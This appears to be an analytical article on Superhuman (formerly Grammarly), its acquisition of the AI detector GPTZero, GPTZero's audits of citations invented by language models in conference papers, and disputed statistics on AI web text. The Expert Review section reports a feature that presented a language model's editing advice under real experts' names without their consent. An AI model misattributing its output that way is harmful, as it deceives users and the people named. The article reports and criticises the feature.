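The company publicised the tool by running it on papers for two of the leading AI conferences. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, December 2025) covered papers then under review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, January 2026) covered papers that NeurIPS had accepted. GPTZero employees wrote both reports, and people checked every citation on both lists.

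| | ICLR 2026 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of paper | Under review | Accepted |
| Papers scanned | 300 of about 20,000 | 4,841 of 5,290 |
| Papers with a confirmed hallucinated citation | 50 | 51 |
| Share of scanned papers | 17% | 1.1% |

The NeurIPS article gives the number of papers as both 51 and 53, but lists 51. The listed papers contain 100 hallucinated citations, at least 13 of them in a single paper about measuring uncertainty in language models. GPTZero says it found hundreds in all, so 1.1% is a minimum.

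At ICLR, the software flagged 90 papers and the human checkers confirmed 50, so 44% of the flagged papers were false alarms. If it missed as little as GPTZero claims, about 250 of the 300 papers were clean and it flagged 40 of those, or 16%. That false-positive rate would make a detector of AI text useless in a classroom, but the software seems quite good for picking out reference lists for an editor to check.

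The 17% is an unreliable estimate for the whole conference. At that rate, more than 3,000 of the 20,000 submissions would have invented references, but Esau and colleagues predicted only hundreds. They don't explain how they chose the 300 submissions, which may not have been a random sample.

They also stress that three to five reviewers read each of the 50 papers and mostly missed the fake references, and that some of the papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10. Only two papers had that average, while 45 averaged 4.5 or lower, and the median was 3. The reviewers may not have checked the references, but they gave most of these papers poor marks anyway. This might partly explain why the rate among accepted papers at NeurIPS was so much lower.

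A hallucinated citation doesn't show that AI wrote the paper. Shmatko and colleagues also ran GPTZero's text detector on the NeurIPS papers. It classed only 2 of the 51 as likely AI-generated and 20 as likely mixed, while the other 29 have neither label. GPTZero suggests that editors use one tool to verify the other, but the two tools' results mostly didn't match on these papers. One likely reason is that many researchers write their own text and use a chatbot to format references.

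The organisers of NeurIPS made a similar point in their reply to Fortune (2026). They suggested that an author might give a language model a partial description of a source and ask it for a formatted reference. This explanation fits at least one case. AutoSciDACT cited an article that doesn't exist, and its authors told GPTZero that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and supplied the real article they had meant to cite. The error was careless and would have misdirected readers, but the authors hadn't made up their evidence.

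Some entries on the list may not involve AI. Two references in a robotics paper give the author as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and one ends with a note that the web address or identifier is "to be updated". A language model could have produced these placeholders, but so could a researcher who meant to fill them in later. The list also includes real articles cited with some wrong authors, a mistake people made before chatbots existed.

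Cui said that AI had made wrong citations more common but gave no figures, as The Decoder, a technology news site, noted. GPTZero could estimate the increase by running the same check on papers from before 2022. Any "hallucinations" it found there would be human errors, and it could subtract errors at that rate from the recent count. Without that baseline, the investigations are good evidence that bad references get through peer review, but weaker evidence of how many AI caused.

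The conferences took the matter seriously, at least for papers not yet accepted. ICLR requires authors to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for its output. Papers with extensive undisclosed use face rejection without further review. Colin Raffel, one of the conference's programme chairs, told BetaKit that he and his colleagues were still rejecting submissions that broke the rules (*Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*). Cui said GPTZero was working with the conference to check all 20,000 submissions. NeurIPS said it was committed to improving its review process. According to GPTZero, NeurIPS policy treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting or revoking a paper.

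In January, Tian told Fortune that ICLR had hired GPTZero to check future submissions. The investigations therefore worked as sales material, and the company had an interest in reporting large numbers and famous names. That interest is a reason to check its totals closely, but it matters less for the individual references, which the lists give in full and anyone can look up.

GPTZero has applied the same method outside science. It checked a US presidential commission's report on children's health, in which journalists had already found errors, and a 234-page report by the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte. Of the 141 citations in the Deloitte report, GPTZero found problems with more than 30 and classed 19 as hallucinated. It advertises that its tool would have saved about $5,000 per citation, which seems to come from dividing the $98,000 at stake in the controversy by those 19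 citations.

### Labels while browsing

In February 2026, GPTZero released AI Vision, which labels posts as a user browses. People use the company's other tools when they have a reason to check a document, but AI Vision runs the detector on whatever the user is reading, including posts by people nobody suspects of using AI.

Posts are often short, and detectors do worst on short texts. If GPTZero wrongly flagged posts as often as it did Amazon reviews in the Chicago audit, a user who scrolled past 200 human-written posts would see about five wrong labels. The current detector may well do better, but few posts come with a writing record or a list of references to check the label against. The writer may also never find out that a reader saw the post marked as AI.

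## How Grammarly became Superhuman and came to sell both AI writing and AI detection, 2009 to early 2026

AI Vision brought GPTZero's detector to pages its users were already reading. Grammarly had worked that way for years, running inside a browser, email program or word processor and marking up text as the user typed. Grammarly (2024) reported more than 40 million daily users across 500,000 apps and websites.

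BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* (2026) names Max Lytvyn, Alex Shevchenko and Dmytro Lider as the founders of Grammarly, which started in 2009. The Recursive's *Grammarly, Rewritten* traces the company's origins to Ukraine. The company was already profitable and had 7 million daily users when the venture capital firm General Catalyst led a $110 million investment in 2017, according to the research firm Sacra. In 2021, Baillie Gifford and BlackRock led another round at a valuation of $13 billion.

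ChatGPT came out the next year and could correct grammar, change the tone of an email or write the whole email. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, the technology journalist Casey Newton says writing assistants had become "a commodity feature" by 2026 and accuses Grammarly of reselling other companies' language models at a markup. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which sells one of the competing chatbots.) Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive, doesn't deny relying on those models. "We sit on top of the models," he told Nilay Patel in March 2026 in The Verge's interview *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*. He argues that the product is useful because it works everywhere, so people don't have to move their text to a chatbot and back.

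### Coda and a new chief executive

On 17 December 2024, Grammarly announced that it would buy Coda, which Mehrotra had co-founded and ran. Coda makes online documents that teams use to plan projects and run meetings. Investors had valued it at $1.4 billion in 2021, but the companies did not disclose the purchase price, according to Bloomberg's *Grammarly Acquires Startup Coda, Bringing Mehrotra as New CEO* (2024). Mehrotra, a former chief product officer of YouTube, became Grammarly's CEO, replacing Rahul Roy-Chowdhury, who stayed on the board. The deal closed in January 2025.

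Coda gave Grammarly a place for people to start documents. Until then, Grammarly had mostly worked on text in other companies' programs. It planned to put its assistant into Coda's documents so that customers could "write with AI from start to finish". Coda also had a tool that retrieves information from a business's other software. With that tool, an assistant could draft a sales email from the customer's file, whereas the old Grammarly could only edit the salesperson's draft.

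### A billion dollars without selling shares

In May 2025, Grammarly raised $1 billion from General Catalyst for sales, marketing and acquisitions, without giving it any shares. BusinessGhana's *Grammarly secures US1B in nondilutive funding* explains that Grammarly must repay the money plus a fixed percentage of the revenue it earns by spending it, up to a cap. Grammarly's announcement doesn't give the percentage or the cap.

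In a simplified example, a company takes $10 million from the fund for advertising and agrees to hand over 25% of the revenue from the customers it gains until the fund has received $11.5 million. If those customers pay $10 million a year, the fund gets $2.5 million a year and the company repays it in under five years. If the advertising brings in half as much revenue, the annual payments halve and repayment takes twice as long. The financing costs the company $1.5 million in both cases, and that amount doesn't rise if the company becomes more valuable.

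A subscription business pays for advertising upfront and earns the money back over years, so growth ties up a lot of capital. With General Catalyst covering those costs, Grammarly could also spend more of its own money on buying other companies.

The General Catalyst financing also spared Grammarly from agreeing on a share price. Roy-Chowdhury had told Bloomberg in September 2024 that the company was worth $13 billion, the same as in 2021. But Outlook Business' *Grammarly Secures $1 Billion in Non-Dilutive Capital from General Catalyst* quoted an unnamed investor who thought the market value was by then significantly lower. An investor putting in $1 billion would have received about 7% of the company at $13 billion, but about 17% at a hypothetical $5 billion, and the fall in value would have been hard to hide. No published sale of new shares has tested the $13 billion valuation since it was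 set in the 2021 boom.

### Revenue, users and schools

Grammarly (2025) reported annual revenue of more than $700 million when it announced the financing. With revenue of $700 million, $13 billion would be over 18 times annual revenue.

Most of the 40 million daily users probably pay nothing. An individual yearly subscription cost $144, so if all of the $700 million had come from these subscriptions, there would have been about 4.9 million, or one for every eight daily users. The real ratio is different because organisations buy in bulk and some people pay monthly.

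Education brought in about a third of the revenue, The Next Web reported in June 2026, which would be roughly $230 million a year. Several universities endorse the product, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. Grammarly depended heavily on the market where people argue most about AI writing, and needed to stay on good terms with both the students who use its software and the institutions that set the rules.

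The published figures show little growth. The company reported 40 million daily users in December 2024, and Mehrotra gave about the same number in March 2026. A year after the financing, press reports still put revenue at "$700m-plus". The company may not have updated these round numbers, but they don't indicate that the acquisitions had brought in many new users.

### Email, a new name and Superhuman Go

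On 1 July 2025, Grammarly announced that it would buy Superhuman, the maker of an email app for people who handle a lot of mail. The app works with Gmail and Outlook, sorts messages and drafts replies. Superhuman's annual revenue was about $35 million, a twentieth of Grammarly's, according to Entrepreneur India's *Grammarly Acquires Superhuman to Bolster AI Productivity Suite*. Investors had valued the company at $825 million in 2021, though SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly acquires email client developer Superhuman* (2025) gives $850 million. Neither company disclosed the purchase price. Rahul Vohra, Superhuman's chief executive, and more than 100 employees joined Grammarly.

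Email was a natural choice. Vohra called it the most common use of Grammarly, and Mehrotra said many professionals spend nearly three hours a day in their inboxes. Superhuman's customers had also increased their use of AI to write email fivefold in a year.

In October 2025, Grammarly renamed itself Superhuman, after the much smaller email business it had just bought. The email app became Superhuman Mail. Mehrotra told The Verge that the company had outgrown its old name. Newton called the new group "an overvalued pile of spaghetti".

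The first product under the new name was Superhuman Go, an assistant that runs as a Chrome and Edge browser extension. It can comment on an email, suggest free times for a meeting or log a customer's problem, according to Johnivan (2025), in *Grammarly Goes ‘Superhuman’ With Major AI Rebrand and New Tool Launch*. Mehrotra presents it as the technology behind Grammarly, opened for others to build on. For example, a business could turn its sales method into an *agent*, a program that monitors what a salesperson types and offers advice.

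In every app, Superhuman's software has to observe what the user is doing, annotate it without getting in the way, and make changes. An AI detector needs only the first two functions, so Superhuman already had most of what it needed to show a detector's results wherever its customers read and write.

Agents of Scale's *Why Grammarly Became Superhuman*, a podcast page, reports that the system makes 100 billion calls to language models a week, across more than a million apps and websites. With 40 million daily users, that is about 360 calls per person per day. Nobody asks for help that often, so most must be small checks that run automatically as people type.

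The company later bought Rows, which makes an AI spreadsheet. Superhuman then had document, email and spreadsheet products that together formed a small rival to the office software of Google and Microsoft. It employed about 1,500 people.

### What it sold on each side

By then, Grammarly's $12-a-month plan included tools for both writing text with AI and checking whether AI had written a text. Subscribers could use the software to generate ideas, produce entire drafts from a prompt, paraphrase sentences and change their tone. The plan also included a plagiarism checker, an AI detector and Authorship, the writing record.

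In May 2025, Grammarly was advertising its own "AI detector" agent, less than a year after it promoted Authorship as an alternative to AI detectors.

Grammarly aimed its detector at writers who want to check their own work before they hand it in, whereas GPTZero's typical customer is a teacher checking somebody else's essay. This helps honest students who fear a false accusation, but it is just as useful to students who want to know whether a chatbot's essay still looks machine-written.

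Grammarly's humanizer makes selling both AI writing and AI detection more awkward. In *Humanize AI*, Grammarly describes a tool that scans text from ChatGPT, Claude or Grammarly itself for "AI-specific patterns", such as an overly formal tone or repetitive phrasing. Grammarly says the tool then rewords the sentences, keeping their meaning, so that the text "reads as if a human wrote it".

Grammarly says its humanizer "does not aim to bypass detection" and that its goal "isn’t to hide AI use", a different pitch from that of a product called Undetectable AI. Grammarly warns that disguising AI use could count as cheating where rules restrict AI or require disclosure, and recommends using Authorship alongside the humanizer.

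But the same page also says that humanized text may lose features "commonly flagged as AI-generated". Any tool that makes text read less like AI will almost unavoidably have this effect, whatever the seller intends. The page lists students among those who would benefit, reminds them to cite AI use and follow their school's policies, and links to the AI detector. A student could use the company's tools alone to generate an essay, humanize it, check the score and repeat until the score was low enough.

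It is unclear how well that would work. The outside tests of humanized text used StealthGPT and Undetectable AI, and Grammarly's tool may change a text less than those tools do. A text that passes Grammarly's own detector might also fail a different one. The disclaimers seem like sincere advice, but they rely on users to be honest, and the users who most need the warning are the least likely to follow it.

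### Expert Review

In March 2026, the company got into trouble over a different feature, Expert Review. Launched in August 2025 for paying customers, it gave AI-generated editing advice under the names of real people who had not agreed to take part. This was a bad mistake for a company that also sold tools to show who wrote what.

When a user clicked a button, the software displayed a message that it was reading the text and finding experts to review it. It then showed a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography of Angwin, an investigative journalist. Brief comments appeared beside the text under each expert's name. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired by" the person, and another button inserted sample wording into the draft.

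The names included Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson, Steven Pinker and less famous academics, as well as dead writers such as Carl Sagan and bell hooks. Users could not pick a reviewer. When Newton tried the feature on a colleague's report of a protest, it used the name of John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, to suggest opening with sensory details such as a chant echoing off glass towers. Carreyrou himself was not involved. Newton found a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page, saying that the names implied no affiliation or endorsement. Mehrotra maintains that the review panel itself carried clear disclosures at the top and bottom.

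Wired reported on the feature on 4 March, and two days later The Verge found that it used the names of The Verge's own journalists, as Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* recounts. Superhuman first let people opt out by email, which was a poor remedy because some of the people named were dead and the rest had no reliable way to find out whether they were included. Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, whose name The Verge had seen in the feature, pasted in many articles but could never get the imitation of her to appear.

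The company then withdrew the feature altogether. When Patel said that this happened only after Angwin sued on 11 March, Mehrotra replied that he had announced the decision "well before there was a lawsuit". But the company was still telling Newton on 9 March that it aimed to improve Expert Review, so the announcement could have come at most about two days before the suit.

Mehrotra apologised and called it "not a good feature" for experts or users. He said that a product manager and a couple of engineers had built it, that hardly anyone used it, and that he had given it no attention until the complaints came. He now wants experts to build their own agents for Superhuman's store, where they would opt in and share the revenue, which the store currently splits 70/30.

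He did not concede that the company had done anything unlawful. He argued that anyone who draws on a writer's work should credit the writer, which requires using the writer's name. Patel objected that there was nothing to credit. The feature had attributed to him a suggestion about adding emotional words to a headline, which he said he had never given anyone in more than 15 years as an editor.

Patel has the stronger argument in this exchange, largely because Mehrotra agreed that nobody can work out how a person edits from that person's published writing. If that is true, the software had no basis for presenting its advice as an application of Patel's or Angwin's ideas, and using their names mainly made a language model's guess seem more authoritative.

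Newton and TechRadar's *‘The feature was not a good feature’* both point out that general chatbots will do much the same as Expert Review on request. Lance Ulanoff, who wrote the TechRadar piece, asked Gemini to edit a news story as Ulanoff, as Patel and as Stephen King, and it did so each time. Newton still thinks Expert Review was worse because Grammarly itself offered the names, as part of a paid product. That seems a fair distinction, since a user who asks a chatbot for an imitation knows that it is one.

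### The class action

Angwin is suing Superhuman in federal court in New York on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) estimates that there are at least hundreds of such people. She is asking for damages, the profits Superhuman made from the names, and an order against further violations.

Her main claims rest on the *right of publicity*, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name and likeness. New York's 1909 law forbids using a living person's name "for the purposes of trade" without written consent. California has a similar statute, and its courts have developed a parallel rule. The fourth claim, unjust enrichment, is an alternative in case the others fail.

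Mehrotra has publicly argued that the feature did not impersonate anyone. But as Patel, a former copyright lawyer, told him, the claims concern the commercial use of names without consent. Superhuman may be able to use a disclaimer to persuade a court that users were not misled, but a disclaimer doesn't show that the people named gave consent. Superhuman's better argument may be that "inspired by", followed by a link to a real book or podcast, is ordinary attribution.

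Where the names came from could also matter, because California's statute covers anyone who "knowingly" uses another person's name. Newton wrote that Grammarly had curated a list of real people, whereas Mehrotra says the names came straight from the language models. If Mehrotra is right, Superhuman might argue that it did not knowingly choose Angwin, although it designed a feature that was bound to name somebody. The company has logs of how people used the feature and expects to have to produce them.

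Superhuman says the claims are without merit and that it will fight them. Ulanoff expects a settlement or a dismissal. The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no ruling as of June 2026, when Superhuman agreed to buy GPTZero.

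## The agreement of June 2026: terms, price, reasons and objections

On 23 June 2026, three months after Angwin sued, Superhuman announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero. The Next Web reported that both founders and GPTZero's 30 employees were to join Superhuman and run a team working on "authenticity". GPTZero would stay on sale as a separate product, and Superhuman would "soon" add it to Superhuman Go, its browser assistant. Superhuman gave no date for this and did not disclose the purchase price.

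The combined team is supposed to build what Superhuman calls an *authenticity layer*, a set of tools that show where a text came from and are available wherever people read and write. Both companies already had a detector, a plagiarism checker and a writing record, so GPTZero's main additions were its citation checker and AI Vision. GPTZero told its daily users that nothing would change for them. It also promised new connections to email programs, the software schools use to run courses and the software employers use to track applicants.

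Some news reports that week said that Superhuman *had acquired* GPTZero, but the companies said only that Superhuman had "agreed to acquire" GPTZero and that GPTZero "plans to join". The deal seems to have closed by the start of October, when Lichtenberg called Superhuman GPTZero's "new parent company" and described Cui as a director of engineering there. In December, AlleyWatch's *Superhuman Acquires Hoop, the AI Task Manager Built by Trello’s Early Executives* (2026) listed GPTZero among Superhuman's recent acquisitions. Neither article gives a closing date, but it is fairly safe to infer that the deal closed between late June and early October.

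### What GPTZero was worth

Tian said that GPTZero had passed 19 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue, after raising $13.5 million from investors. That revenue is about $1.60 a year per registered user, so most users presumably pay nothing. It is also more than $900,000 per employee, roughly twice Superhuman's figure.

The $30 million is the company's own figure, but it fits reasonably well with estimates from Sacra, which put GPTZero's annual recurring revenue at $6.8 million at the end of 2024 and $24 million in 2025. Sacra attributes part of the growth to large contracts, such as a partnership with the American Federation of Teachers that gave 1.7 million educators access. If all three figures are right, revenue more than tripled in 2025 and then grew by another quarter before the deal. Growth had probably slowed, but GPTZero was not struggling.

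There are two clues to the price. PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, valued GPTZero at more than $88 million, or about 2.9 times its revenue. But a source told Lichtenberg that the deal represented "at least a 10x return" on the $13.5 million GPTZero had raised, which suggests a price of at least $135 million, or 4.5 times revenue.

PitchBook's number is a valuation, not a report of what Superhuman paid. It may well date from the 2024 funding round, before GPTZero had most of its current revenue. The source's figure is therefore probably a better guide to the price, although people close to a deal often have an interest in making it look successful.

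The true price could also be well above $135 million. Taken literally, a tenfold return means the investors who put in $13.5 million got $135 million back. But they owned only part of GPTZero, and the founders and employees presumably owned much of the rest. If the investors held 40%, a made-up figure, the whole company would have sold for about $338 million.

| Reading | Value of GPTZero | Multiple of revenue |
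|---|---|---|
| PitchBook's valuation | Over $88 million | Over 2.9 |
| The price was ten times the money raised | $135 million | 4.5 |
| Investors owned 40% and got ten times their money back | $338 million | 11.3 |

Only the first row is a published valuation, and the others are calculated from a single remark by an unnamed source. The companies haven't said whether Superhuman paid in cash or in its own shares. If it paid partly in shares, the tenfold return depends on how the source valued those shares, and Superhuman's $13 billion valuation dates from 2021.

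Even the highest of these prices is less than half of Superhuman's annual revenue, so the company could probably afford the purchase. But GPTZero's $30 million in annual revenue adds only about 4% to Superhuman's, so Superhuman was probably after something other than the existing subscriptions.

### Reach

The Next Web concluded that the reason for the deal was reach. Superhuman reports 40 million daily users and says that Go works in a million apps and websites. GPTZero has 19 million registered users, but many of them may have checked one essay and never come back.

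GPTZero's founders got to know Alex Shevchenko, a co-founder of Grammarly, in 2025, and met Mehrotra through him. GPTZero says Mehrotra won it over with the idea that a large buyer should act as a "trampoline" for a smaller company, helping it grow instead of simply absorbing it. The idea is attractive to founders, and one would expect a buyer to present an acquisition that way.

Email is the most concrete example. GPTZero says detection inside the inbox was among its largest and most consistent feature requests. It could have built this alone, and had already listed Gmail and Outlook among the places where it planned to offer AI Vision, but too few people had its software installed. Superhuman has millions of email users across Grammarly and Superhuman Mail.

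If 1% of Superhuman's 40 million daily users paid an extra $5 a month for detection, they would bring in $24 million a year, four-fifths of what GPTZero earned from its whole business. Nobody knows whether 1% would pay, but GPTZero would have found it very hard to reach 40 million people by itself.

Email is also one of the hardest kinds of text for a detector to classify. Many emails are only a few dozen words long, and detectors do worst on short texts. People use Grammarly most often for email, so the detector would often be checking messages that Superhuman's own software had edited. GPTZero labels polished text "Mixed", and a salesperson who pays for Grammarly may object to customers seeing that label on every message.

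### Half of new articles, or 16% of the internet

Superhuman's other commercial argument is that people increasingly want to know what AI wrote. It calls Grammarly's detector one of its fastest-growing products and says demand has spread from schools to recruiting, publishing and law. The main statistic it cites is that AI now writes half of the articles published online.

That number comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies rank in search results. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each page had to be an article or listicle of at least 100 words, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, with hidden markup that identifies it as an article to search engines.

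The researchers ran every page through Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and reduced each result to "primarily AI" or "primarily human". For each quarter, they averaged the three detectors' shares of "primarily AI" pages. The average reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 49.9%.

They also measured the detectors' errors. On 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, GPTZero had a false-positive rate of 1.4%, while Pangram and Copyleaks each had a rate of 1.8%. On 6,000 articles the researchers generated with three recent models, GPTZero missed 0.07%, Pangram 1.4% and Copyleaks 2.0%. Because AI text is so common, correcting for these errors lowers the 49.9% figure only to about 49.6%.

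Graphite's 1.4% figure for GPTZero is higher than the false-positive rate Superhuman announced, which was below 1%. The difference may arise because Graphite counted "Mixed" verdicts as flags, and because some site owners may have updated old articles with AI without changing the date.

A more serious problem is that an article written by a person and tidied up by a chatbot could count as "primarily AI". Graphite put every article that GPTZero labeled "Mixed" into that category, and GPTZero uses that label for human writing that AI has polished. Graphite also counted text that Pangram calls "AI-assisted" towards an article's AI share. These labels were rare (6.4% of articles for GPTZero and 1.9% for Pangram), so they probably don't change the total by more than a few percentage points. But Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that people had edited, which must be a common way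 to produce web articles.

GPTZero and the other two companies whose detectors Graphite used all stand to gain from a high estimate. GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* describes the study as a partnership, while Graphite thanks the three companies only for the use of their products. Still, the companies compete with one another and their detectors showed a similar trend, so the estimate seems sound for the kind of article Graphite sampled.

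Both companies then overstated Graphite's finding. Superhuman's press release correctly referred to articles, but Superhuman wrote in a blog post about the deal that "half of the internet is now AI-generated", and GPTZero wrote the same of "content on the internet". Graphite's finding doesn't support either claim, because most pages on the internet are not new and many are not articles.

GPTZero's own tracker, IsTheInternetAI.com, gave a much lower figure that week, putting the AI share of "the internet" at 16%, as BetaKit noted on 24 June. The tracker runs GPTZero's detector on texts from five platforms. The first column below comes from a snapshot earlier in June, when the tracker had scanned 2.98 million texts. The second comes from beSpacific's *The internet is filling up with AI*, a blog post that copied some of the tracker's figures around the time of the deal.

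| Platform | Earlier in June | Around 24 June |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 4.8% | Not given |
| X | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Substack | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| Medium | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| LinkedIn | 39.5% | Not given |
| All texts scanned | 14.4% | 16.0% |

The share of AI text on Medium rose by half in a few weeks, and writers there are very unlikely to have changed their habits that much in so short a time. The daily figures probably depend a good deal on which texts the tracker scans. The total also depends on the mix of platforms, since the share in the earlier snapshot was 39.5% on LinkedIn but 4.8% on Reddit.

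Graphite's 50% figure and GPTZero's 16% figure are compatible because they cover different parts of the internet, and neither describes all of it. Graphite measured new articles on sites that make some effort to rank in search engines, and GPTZero measured posts on a handful of platforms.

Two independent teams came closer to that later in the year. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July. Pangram flagged 10% of all the pages, but over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August.

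| What the researchers counted | AI share |
|---|---|
| New English-language articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| English-language pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | Over a third |
| Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Texts on five platforms, late June 2026 | 16% |
| English-language pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |

Much of the spread arises because some estimates cover only new pages and others cover all pages. If half of new pages came from AI and the old ones stayed online, the share among all pages would rise only gradually towards half. The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, since both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector. However, Visokay and colleagues also corrected for detector errors, weighted their sample to match the whole archive and left out pages with very little text. It isn't clear which of these choices matters most.

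Superhuman also repeated the tracker's forecast that "at this rate" the internet will be entirely AI in about five years. This is a poor forecast, made by extending recent growth on X, LinkedIn and Reddit until the AI share reaches 100%. Superhuman put it directly after Graphite's 50% figure, although Graphite had found almost no growth in that share since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) had reported the same study in May as a sign that AI writing had levelled off. Visokay and colleagues found fast growth among all pages, of 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, but even at that rate the AI share wouldn't reach 100% until about 2036.

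GPTZero's rising revenue is better evidence of demand than these percentages or any other estimate of how much AI text exists, because such estimates don't show how many people will pay to find out what AI wrote. Superhuman also says in its own blog post that, according to Graphite, 86% of the articles that appear in Google Search are still written by humans, so people who find articles through Google see far less AI text than the headline number suggests.

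### Whether two detectors are better than one

Superhuman already had an AI detector and justified buying GPTZero with the slogan "Two AI detectors are better than one". Whether that is true depends on how Superhuman combines them and how often they make the same mistakes.

Suppose each detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that their errors are independent. If Superhuman flags a text when *either* detector does, an AI text goes unflagged only when both miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so the detection rate rises to 99%. But a human text now goes unflagged only if neither detector flags it, so the false-positive rate nearly doubles to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%. If Superhuman instead requires *both* to flag a text, the detection rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the false-positive rate to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

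The last column applies each rule to 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Either detector flags | 99% | 1.99% | 15% |
| Both detectors flag | 81% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A school that wants to avoid false accusations should require both detectors to flag a text. A website trying to filter out spam might prefer to act when either one does. Superhuman did not say in June which rule it would use. Showing two scores and leaving the choice to the reader could be risky, because a suspicious teacher may believe the higher one, which has the same effect as the "either" rule and produces twice the false positives.

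Shared errors shrink the benefit. If each detector errs at a rate *e* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both err on the same text is

*e*² + ρ · *e*(1 − *e*)

If ρ is 0, the errors are independent and only the first term remains. If ρ is 1, the detectors always fail on the same texts, so the second detector is useless. In the example above, with a correlation of 0.5, both detectors would miss the same 5.5% of AI texts instead of 1%, so the "either" rule would catch 94.5%. The effect on the "both" rule is much worse, because its false-positive rate would rise to 0.5%, fifty times the rate with independent errors. Adding the second detector would then only halve the false-positive rate of a single detector.

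*Synthetic Sources?* tested GPTZero and Pangram on 105 articles from sites with a reputation for mass-producing AI text, which allows a rough check of whether the two detectors miss the same articles. If AI wrote all 105, as the researchers assume, Pangram missed 33 and GPTZero missed 32. If the misses were independent, about 10 articles would have been missed by both. But the detectors disagreed on only 19 articles, so both missed the same 23, a correlation of nearly 0.6.

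Flagging an article when either detector did would have caught 78% of the 105, compared with about 69% for each alone. The second detector helped, but less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent, when the two together would have caught 90%. People may have written some of the 23 articles that neither detector flagged, in which case the detectors were right about those and their errors overlap less.

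Detectors are trained on similar collections of text, and a plain, formulaic essay can mislead any of them, so it's not surprising that they fail on the same texts. The overlap is likely to be greater between detectors from one company. Visokay and colleagues decided not to use Pangram's commercial detector alongside its open one for their estimates, because the two detectors' errors were too closely correlated to count as independent readings. Superhuman's argument relies on its detectors having been trained on different data. If the combined team pools that data, each detector may improve, but checking a text with both will be less useful.

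The case for combining detectors looks weaker for the two Superhuman now owns, GPTZero and Grammarly's. In the test by GPTZero's own researchers, GPTZero caught 99.6% of AI texts and Grammarly's detector caught 76.5%, each with a false-positive rate of 0.08%. Flagging a text when either detector does could add at most 0.4 percentage points to GPTZero's detection rate, while requiring both to flag it would lower that rate by at least 23 points. If Grammarly's detector is as good as its RAID score suggests, both are nearly perfect on that kind of text, which again leaves little to gain. A second detector would help most with polished and humanized text, where there is more room to improve, but no published figures show how well the two would work together on it.

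Superhuman's data may provide a better technical argument for the acquisition. When someone accepts a correction from Grammarly, the software has handled both the original and the edited wording. GPTZero's researchers had to make such pairs artificially. Real pairs might help train a detector to distinguish corrected sentences from generated ones, though a chatbot will have written some of the originals. Superhuman would also need its customers' permission to use their writing this way. In June it spoke of combining GPTZero's skills with its own expertise in "how humans actually write", but did not explain what data it would use.

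### One company on both sides

Superhuman sells a humanizer, software that writes text, and now two detectors. The Next Web described the combination as selling "the poison and the antidote in one suite". Begeek's *GPTZero rejoint Superhuman pour renforcer la détection de contenus IA* (2026) called the purchase logical on paper but much less so given the buyer's business, and said it raised questions of credibility.

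That criticism is unfair to most of what Grammarly does, since correcting someone's commas does no harm, but the conflict of interest is real. A teacher or editor who buys a detector needs it to be equally strict with every source of AI text, including its owner's products. In 2024, GPTZero had presented itself as independent of AI companies, which it could no longer do after the deal.

Superhuman has a financial incentive to make GPTZero more lenient towards text polished with Grammarly, even if that makes the detector slightly worse. Superhuman's revenue is more than 20 times GPTZero's. If flags on such text drove away customers who bring in 5% of Superhuman's revenue, the company would lose about $35 million a year, more than GPTZero's total revenue.

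The conflict of interest could matter even if nobody rigged the detector. GPTZero's researchers already decide how much editing turns human writing into "polished" writing, and they keep the limits secret. Moving the upper limit so that more of Grammarly's edits count as human would be easy to defend, because many teachers allow help with grammar. It might even be the right decision, but the company making it would benefit, and outsiders would see only that the number of flags had fallen.

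Superhuman also has an opposing incentive, because it can sell more of its products if people worry about AI text. A student who fears a false accusation, for example, has a reason to pay for a detector to check an essay in advance, or for a plan with a fuller writing record. This incentive may be why Superhuman was so ready to announce that half of the internet is AI-generated. GPTZero had the same incentive before the deal, as does any company that sells only detection.

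The humanizer's developers could also now test their rewrites against GPTZero as often as they liked and keep whatever passed, which would make the detector less useful to every customer. Alternatively, GPTZero's team could train the detector on the humanizer's output, which would make it very good at catching that output and so more useful. Superhuman did not rule out either possibility in its June announcements.

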